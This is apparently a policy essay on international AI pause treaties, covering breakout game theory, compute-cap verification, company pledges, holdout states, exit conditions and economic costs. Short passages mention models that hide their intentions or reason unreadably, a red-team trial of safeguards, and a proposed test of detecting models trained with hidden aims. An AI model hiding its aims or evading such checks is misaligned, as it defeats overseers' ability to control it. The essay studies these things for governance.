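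In this model, monitoring can deter a country from cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out anyway would succeed with probability e^(−0.383), or about 68 per cent. Even if both countries bore the highest monitoring cost they would accept, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would require a rate of 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

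That may be enough for a government that weighs average gains and losses, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who believes, as MIRI does, that a single successful breakout could end in human extinction. A government might also cheat because it misjudged the odds, or because its leaders valued control more than Gan assumes.

### How much the dates can bear

Gan presents all these dates as illustrations. No evidence establishes how much governments value survival or control, and the price of monitoring is also an assumption. The direction of change deserves more weight than the dates. If compute grows while capabilities stand still, a later breakout takes less time.

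The payoffs also assume much less danger than the simulations they are based on. In those simulations, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a completed 36-month pause carries a 2.3 per cent risk. At those levels, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume the race would not be credible. Safety research lowers the risk of a race, which makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. Greater danger can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce when the only punishment is to resume the race, as in this model, which excludes sanctions and force.

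The 2.3 per cent figure holds only if the country that finishes first ends the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. If both countries continue until they finish, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

Gan may also count too much as a breakout, because the model treats being overtaken as a strategic loss even if the leader later regains the lead. If the leader waited out all 36 months, the follower would pass it and then slow down, because it would have nobody left to learn from. The leader would still be the first to build AI better than top experts in every field, at month 39.6. Whether a temporary lead is decisive depends on what a country could do with it.

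This helps explain why Plan A estimates that a cheater would need more than a decade, while Gan estimates a year or less. Gan's figure is the time needed to catch up with existing AI, for a follower that gets much of its knowledge from the leader and is still adding compute. Plan A estimates how long a secret project would take to go far beyond existing AI using hidden chips that it can hardly replace. Treaty designers need both estimates, because a rival that has only caught up may already be dangerous.

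Policies would lengthen the window if they slowed the follower's learning from the leader or the growth of its research capacity. In Gan's model, halving the rate of learning adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, and halving the growth of research capacity adds 1.3 months. The first result is a problem for Plan A, which would publish nearly all research. The second understates what a limit on chips could do later in a pause, because the window shrinks as compute grows. Under a production cap like the one the MIRI draft allows, catch-up time would fall more slowly or stop falling, unless secret algorithmic progress made up for the limit on chips.

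### Whether a limit is enforceable

No treaty could guarantee that a well-prepared state stayed under its cap. Running at 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half, match the compute of Grok 4's training run in 29 days and reach 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. Even 20,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. Enforcement could still limit a cheating state's compute and slow its progress. Training a model that needed 100 times Grok 4's compute would take about eight years on 500,000 H100s, unless better algorithms reduced the requirement first. Limits therefore look enforceable against large and sustained violations if governments start tracking chips early and dangerous models continue to need a great deal of compute, but not against a hidden project that needs only a few thousand chips.

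Some of the necessary checks work today. Inspectors with access to a declared data centre can count its chips, watch them with the kind of camera that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as already standard, and, as a last resort, cut the power and confirm that it stays off. The concentrated supply chain makes new chips traceable. Satellites can pick out most large sites, and one with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper also rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as usable within a year. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and training spread over many small clusters would be even harder to find. Tools for checking what a chip is doing without exposing its owner's secrets are mostly prototypes.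 They include monitors on chips and networks, cryptographic proof of what a company trained, and repeated computations that inspectors compare with the original. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

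## Holdout states, unilateral pauses and reciprocal pledges

The two countries in Gan's model stop on the same day. In practice, some company or government has to stop first, or at least promise to, and each has a reason to wait for the others.

### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the usual argument against a lone pause. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, adds that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, describes the same reasoning more critically in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague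 warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, saying the company understands the stakes but races anyway because it believes nobody else will act responsibly.

The argument applies to countries too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

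All this assumes that whoever takes the lead is less careful, which is true of some rivals but perhaps not all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, but ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI took over, the new leader would not obviously be less careful. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

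### Reasons to stop anyway

When a leader stops, its followers also lose a source of new discoveries to copy, which is why the follower in Gan's analysis needs about 12 months to close a six-month gap. This delay helps a country that stops alone more than a company that does so. If Anthropic stopped alone, everyone behind it could still learn from OpenAI and Google.

Under Gan's payoffs, a country that stops racing while its rival continues cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 20 per cent but lowers its own payoff from 1.0 to 0.6. These payoffs are based on a value of only 1 for survival, against 4 for strategic control. If survival is worth s, the country gets 0.8s − 0.2 by stopping and 0.6(s + 2) − 0.8 by racing, so stopping is better whenever s is above 3. A government that valued survival more than three-quarters as much as control would therefore stop even if its rival did not. This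 no longer holds if the rival is so careless that the risk stays at 40 per cent when it races alone, because the country that stops then gives up its share of control without making anyone safer.

A pause might also persuade others to follow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes such imitation to competition for staff and customers. This imitation is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy a pause, because providing desks and laptops for evaluators costs far less than halting training.

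Others think the question is partly moral. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, MIRI's president, asks whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. He has no confident answer, but argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice.

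### What makes a conditional pledge credible

In a reciprocal pledge, a developer or state promises to stop if others verifiably stop. Nobody has to give up a lead, but two sincere pledges can still achieve nothing, because each party may wait for the other to stop first. The parties need a common date for stopping, or somebody with the authority to call the halt.

Suppose five named companies each deposit $10 billion with a neutral body. They agree that if the body's testers find a model able to do a month of an AI researcher's work, all five will stop training runs above 10^25 FLOP the following Monday. Inspectors stationed in their data centres check that they have stopped, and a company that keeps training loses its deposit. Each company knows which others must stop, what would trigger the halt and how it would learn of a breach. The deposit matters because a company close to a breakthrough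 may care little about its reputation.

### Anthropic's pledges in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had unilaterally pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. The new policy describes a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what every developer does. In the policy, Anthropic concedes that no developer had yet had to pause while others continued, but it considers this likely enough to prepare for.

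The reasoning is coherent, but most of it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company withdrew the pledge before it ever had to stop, which is when keeping such a promise would start to require a sacrifice. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

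Narrower commitments replaced the old one. Two of them could still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. *When AI builds itself* added a reciprocal statement in June.

| Statement | Condition | What Anthropic would do | Who judges the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before February 2026 | Safeguards for the next capability level are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Anthropic |
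| Policy of February 2026, if Anthropic leads | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone | Anthropic |
| Policy of February 2026, if rivals are careful | Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs | Anthropic |
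| *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | Verification systems exist, and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow or stop | "Expects" to slow down or pause temporarily | Not stated |

Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Their own statement specifies none of these. It does not name the other developers, so it is unclear whether a Chinese company seven months behind would count as near the frontier. The means of checking compliance do not exist yet, although Anthropic promises to help build them. The statement sets no penalty if Anthropic goes back on its word, and the word "expect" makes the pause a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. The statement is still useful, because a government or a rival can now ask Anthropic to sign something more specific.

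The February commitments are more precise, but Anthropic's board can change them after consulting the company's trust. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

Events since June have given rivals more reason for doubt. Nolan notes that the statement came about a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that some observers suspected it was meant to stir up hype. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers speed limits, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His remarks make a complete halt by Anthropic harder to imagine, but they do not retract the June statement, which also covers slowing down.

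On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of quietly weakening its safety pledges while racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers specifically criticise Anthropic for removing its unilateral pause commitments. They also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

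The number of signatures does not measure support for a pause. Signatories include Soares and the physicist Max Tegmark, who fear superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They probably agree on little beyond the view that Anthropic should not exploit a reputation for safety.

### Where the other leading companies stand

OpenAI has put more emphasis on governments. In June it argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. This position is reasonable, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything until governments act. By September Altman had gone further, saying that companies need not wait for legislation, or for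 an exemption from competition law, before addressing safety. The exemption could matter for a joint pause, since rivals who agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel.

Elon Musk of xAI also said in September that AI development needs to slow down. At Meta, Zhao signed the employees' statement calling for tools that could slow it. Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. These remarks show that leaders of several rival companies see the same problem, but they don't specify who would pause or what would trigger a pause, so nobody could tell whether a company had broken a commitment.

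A pledge among American companies would also leave out China. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that Anthropic's discussion of a pause never mentions the word "China", and thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. Amodei does want Washington to negotiate with Beijing, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. The two sides would then agree to test models before release, and only then try to set a speed limit on self-improving AI. Amodei argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". A speed limit is therefore easier to accept than a halt, but perhaps harder to verify, since inspectors would have to measure how fast a rival was progressing.

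### Which holdout states could matter

Even if the US and China agreed, other states could refuse to join. A holdout might have capable developers, as France does with Mistral, or part of the chip supply chain, as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands do. It might have only money and data centres. A holdout that supplies chips or chipmaking equipment would be especially damaging because it could equip the others.

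The number of holdouts that matter depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s. At MIRI's 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone would cost about $5 billion, which limits the possible holdouts to rich states and large companies. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed tenfold a year, two years later the same capability would take 1,600 chips costing $50 million, which almost any government could afford.

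In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a holdout that has just bought enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke therefore suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could resume development before the holdout caught up. This protects members, but one determined outsider could cause the whole agreement to collapse. Members could wait longer if they could track or block the holdout's chips.

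### What members could offer or threaten

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the US and China to attract nearly every other state because of the two countries' influence. Members could offer security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Giving states remote access to chips in a monitored data centre would be safer than supplying the chips, since a state that later left the agreement could not take the chips with it.

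The MIRI draft would respond to states that still refuse with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. Export controls should work best on countries that cannot make their own chips, though smuggling into China suggests that some chips would get through. Economic pressure would be much weaker against the US or China. Finke assumes that if great powers cannot switch off one another's AI infrastructure, their main reason to keep an agreement is that breaking it would damage their reputations. Amodei would keep American export controls on China even during negotiations, which would prevent Washington from offering to lift them, one of the most attractive concessions it could make.

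### Protective Actions

As a last resort, the MIRI draft allows Protective Actions, which can include chip seizures, sabotage and military strikes. Article XII lets any party act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is developing superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the acting party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. The other parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression or retaliate against it.

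Scher and colleagues base this on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They state the threat openly, though similar treaties leave it implicit, because they think clarity strengthens deterrence and makes misuse less likely.

The legal basis is contestable. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one, so the draft stretches self-defence to cover a danger that many governments doubt. The promise not to retaliate binds only the parties, so a holdout, which never agreed to the draft, would be free to hit back if attacked. The US or China could probably veto a finding that its own action was unjustified. Smaller states might reasonably see the draft's article as permission for two great powers to bomb their data centres.

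### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

States could make the same threat without a treaty, an idea sometimes called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence. If two rivals could each carry out the threat, neither would gain by racing ahead, because the other would disable its project before it finished. Neither would have to trust the other's promises or let inspectors in.

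But each would have to detect the project and identify its purpose in time. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also serve hospitals and banks, and its owner might see an attack on it as the start of a war. States that fear sabotage also have a reason to bury, scatter and hide their chips, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. Plan A's foreign data centres are partly meant to reduce the risk of escalation, because a country could destroy its rival's chips there without striking the rival's homeland.

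The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are not very reassuring. The Stuxnet cyberweapon, reportedly a joint American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. This delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it, and Israel and the US still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 a bombing campaign followed Iraq's refusal to comply with weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the US and China could, so the threat would be most dangerous to carry out against the two states most able to build superintelligence.

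## Ending a pause: resumption criteria and staged exits

Governments would have to agree on how a pause would end before it begins, because some potential supporters fear that it would never end and others that it would end too soon. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, cites Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and went on to phase out nuclear power altogether. The essay predicts that governments would extend a temporary AI pause by default. If companies had to prove that a model was safe, they might fail for decades, since the model could be hiding its intentions. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, and they want a treaty that could last for decades.

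Compromise is easiest at the start, when each government needs the others to sign. Once the pause is in force, a country that benefits from it can refuse any exit that would end that benefit.

### Relaxation, termination and withdrawal

Governments can loosen a pause by raising the cap, say from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, once they have met a relaxation condition. They can also end the agreement, which removes both the limits and the inspectors, or one state can withdraw while the others stay bound. Raising the cap in steps is the most cautious option because the inspectors remain and governments can stop at the new level if they dislike the results.

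Earlier treaties offer many models for withdrawal but none for ending an agreement that has succeeded. Finke reviewed the agreements below and three others, on climate change, biological weapons and banning nuclear weapons, and found that none states when it has achieved its purpose and can end.

| Treaty | Duration | How a state can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
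| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, then left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The US left in 2002 |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on ozone | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
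| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Later treaties replaced it, and the last expired in 2026 |

Finke gives the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three. Arms treaties don't need a clause that lifts restrictions once they have succeeded, because nobody expects nuclear weapons to become safe. An AI pause is usually meant to be temporary, so its drafters would have to invent such a clause.

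The "extraordinary events" clauses let a state decide for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. The US used one to leave the ABM Treaty and build missile defences. Many states still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that did not stop its weapons programme.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not reliably stop states from leaving. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes leave if a fundamental change of circumstances transforms its obligations. Finke thinks this could apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. However, the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and treaty designers are already discussing this possibility.

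### Seven conditions and four tests

Finke compares seven kinds of condition, partly by how accurate and verifiable they are. An accurate condition is met only when the risk has actually fallen, even if companies try to game it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. Finke also considers how well each condition preserves sovereignty, meaning states' freedom to change their minds, and whether earlier treaties provide a successful precedent.

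| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
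| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

In choosing a criterion for ending a pause, Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That favours progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. A council of experts could judge that progress by estimating the chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or tolerate more risk. The council could instead set specific problems for researchers to solve. Solutions would be easier to check, but the problems might not cover all of the danger.

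A fixed date is simple to verify, but it is no evidence of safety, and developers who expect the ban to lapse can prepare to resume at full speed. The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. A few years without incidents involving restricted models would be weak evidence about stronger ones, and anyone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause an incident on purpose. A global project would remove much of the pressure to race, but if the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the ban in force by refusing.

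### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends an agreement with an initial term of five years. The parties would set up an organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

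Finke's proposal adapts the two-stage approach to protecting the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention, governments mainly committed to research because they did not yet know what to restrict. They added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI is developing too fast for that order, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

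The weak point is disagreement between the parties. A government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and every extension, and the limits would disappear after five years. The MIRI draft instead has no end date, and either the US or China can block a higher cap, so either government could prolong the halt alone. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely. Drafters could also provide for a small rise in the cap after a deadlock, so that neither side could get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

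Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre. The quickest so far took about that long, although the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. About 72 per cent of 86 international agreements had longer notice periods. A training run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days, not the large data centre Finke assumes. An outsider could probably install those chips in an existing building in much less than four months.

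Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice because they worry more about a state leaving than about an outsider catching up. During that year, the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers, such as kill switches that the US and China would install in each other's clusters. A long notice period would slow members' response to an outsider that was catching up, so a treaty could let all members resume together at short notice in that case and require long notice only from a state that left alone.

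### What MIRI and Plan A require

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the limits: a years-long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a jointly monitored project that proceeds cautiously. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. These ideas appear in the report that accompanies the draft agreement. The draft's withdrawal article states only that the agreement has unlimited duration. The parties would hold a review conference every three years. Researchers would struggle to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work while the cap prevented them from testing those methods on stronger models.

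Under Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the US and China would pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, these expert-level systems would work on alignment inside data centres built to contain them. Around 2040, if people had become very certain that the AI was aligned, they would give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear war. Building superintelligence would need stronger proof and might take much longer.

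Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the pause in Plan A could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. That is hard to reconcile with the plan's case against stopping completely. According to passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, even a well-run shutdown might collapse into another race within about a decade. If alignment was still unsolved in 2040, governments might have to choose between restarting without a solution and relying on a deal that could soon fail. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A.

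### Whether capability would jump at the restart

Chips and ideas can accumulate during a pause, creating what researchers call an overhang, the gap between the AI that developers have and the AI they could quickly build if the limits disappeared. A cap of 10^24 FLOP creates an overhang on the first day, since repeating Grok 4's training run would take 500 times as much compute. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow 1,024-fold in five years (2^10), and the largest possible run could be about 500,000 times the cap. Limits on chip production would prevent much of that growth, but ideas are harder to restrict. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, so developers might have years of new methods not yet tested at full scale.

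The problem is worse under Plan A, which holds back algorithms while compute grows. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could therefore happen 25 times faster, in two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could happen about 600 times faster, in less than a day. A commenter objects that some research steps take a fixed time however many chips are available, which makes the one-day figure doubtful, but even two weeks would leave governments very little time to react.

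Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal fails. Davidson doubts that governments would do this. As with nuclear deterrence, a country would hesitate to destroy its rival's data centres because the rival would retaliate in kind. The attacker would also have to destroy the rival's chip plants and robot factories, by then most of the physical economy, or the rival could quickly rebuild. Davidson leans towards halting hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. That would leave fewer spare chips at the restart, but software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does, and the resulting models might reason in forms people cannot read.

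The overhang objection has little historical support. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose rapidly once drivers could use jet engines developed for aircraft. Even then it did not quite return to its earlier trend. The post suggests that overhangs are rare because bans rarely end completely, investors and talented people move elsewhere, and a ban reduces demand for the inputs. The last reason fits the MIRI draft fairly well, since its Council could limit chip production, but not Plan A, under which companies would keep buying chips to serve customers.

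An overhang also does not automatically make a pause worse than no pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that the overhang objection holds only if a side effect of the delay outweighs the delay itself. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes a full catch-up as unlikely, because developers who pause also miss progress that would have helped them make further progress.

Extra compute could make a controlled restart safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a case in which compute quadruples in a year. A company that starts a year late can then follow its original development path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. This works only if somebody stops the company from spending the whole surplus on faster development, so the parties would need to limit total research compute as well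 as the size of each training run.

### A release in four steps

A hypothetical treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP could raise it tenfold at a time, with a different test before each rise.

| Step | New cap | H100s for a 90-day run at the cap | What the parties test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | Whether inspections work |
| 2 | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | Whether safeguards prevent misuse |
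| 3 | 10^27 FLOP, in a joint project only | 320,000 | Whether people can detect and control hidden aims |
| 4 | No fixed cap, but licences based on capability | Varies | Whether the safeguards have lasted and society is prepared |

Before the cap rose for the first time, inspectors would have to account for the registered chips and find unregistered clusters that a neutral team had set up to test them. The parties would also have to settle any outstanding accusations of cheating. The new cap would still be below the compute used for many existing models, so a mistake at this step should be less dangerous than one made later.

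The misuse test should last for months and be open to the public. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system's safeguards, and none got harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days.

For the third step, one team could train models to have hidden aims, and independent teams would have to identify which models had them. Finke also suggests requiring researchers to explain a model's outputs through a complete set of features people can understand. Nobody can yet do that for a frontier model, so the release might stop here for years. If the parties went ahead, the joint project would be training at twice the compute of Grok 4, with better methods.

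The last step would require the joint project to run for several years without a serious failure, and each government to publish a plan for handling job losses and other disruption. Licences would then depend on what a model could do. The inspectors would stay, because the parties might need to restore a cap.

Algorithmic progress would make each rise in the compute cap larger in effect than in nominal terms. If methods improved tenfold a year, a tenfold rise in the cap after a year of testing would allow 100 times the effective compute of the models tested at the start of that year. To limit the increase to tenfold, the parties would have to leave the cap unchanged, because better methods alone would account for all of it.

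Lowering the cap again would not be enough to undo an increase, because the new models would already exist. Developers would therefore have to keep each new model's parameters sealed inside monitored data centres until the model had passed the next test.

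## Economic costs and forgone benefits

The longer governments keep a cap in place, the more it costs. Companies lose the use of some investments, the economy forgoes growth, new medicines and scientific results arrive later, and enforcement costs money. These costs depend heavily on whether people may keep running existing models.

| Cost | If existing models keep running | If governments switch them off too |
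|---|---|---|
| Stranded investment | Data centres can still serve customers but not train bigger models | Most AI data centres stand idle |
| Forgone growth | Businesses keep adopting today's models but get few better ones | Businesses also lose tools they already use |
| Later medicine and science | Researchers keep their current tools | Researchers lose many of those as well |
| Enforcement | Inspectors must tell inference from forbidden training | Inspectors need only check that the chips are off |

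Keeping existing models therefore removes a large part of the first three costs, but makes enforcement more expensive.

### The scale of the costs today

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. A cap would not waste all of that money, because the total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, and companies could cancel some orders and use many of the buildings for inference. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 per cent of its value. At that rate, a year's delay at a site the size of New Carlisle would cost about $5.5 billion. If the site could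 still run existing models, its owner would lose only the extra revenue expected from better ones.

The AI boom has so far added less to the economy than the spending suggests, because most of the money is spent on imports. Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effects of the stock market boom. A crash could cost more than the boom has added. The philosopher Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a pause could cause a recession, after which people might increasingly see the world as a fight over limited resources.

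Future growth matters more than these gains, but nobody can estimate it well. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's capabilities would transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did. That would make the economic cost of a cap fairly low. But in Plan A's scenario, GDP grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, even with its slowdown. If that forecast is plausible, a stricter cap like MIRI's would forgo an enormous amount of growth.

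The forgone medical benefits could be larger still. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, which comes to about 310 million in five years. That is an upper limit on the deaths AI could have prevented during a five-year delay, since no AI would prevent every death from its first day. Exemptions for specialised medical AI would reduce the loss further.

Enforcement looks like the smallest of the four costs. On Plan A's estimates, the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent, or $35 million to $350 million, to the price of a new site like New Carlisle. Inspectors and intelligence work would cost extra. In Gan's game-theory model, rivals cooperate only if each one's monitoring costs don't exceed its gains.

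### Income against survival

Economists compare delay with risk by expressing both in the same unit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

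value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption ≤ growth rate ÷ annual risk

If the annual risk is 1 per cent, society should continue until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to five times. People already value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, so society should stop immediately. Doubling the risk therefore reverses the advice, and Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

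The answer also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the 1 per cent annual risk for 40 years, which would raise incomes 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that, as economists often assume, well-being has a ceiling. In one such case (γ = 2 in the table below), society should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

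Jones then treats AI as a single gamble and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the table, γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1.

| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
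| Growth of 10 per cent a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

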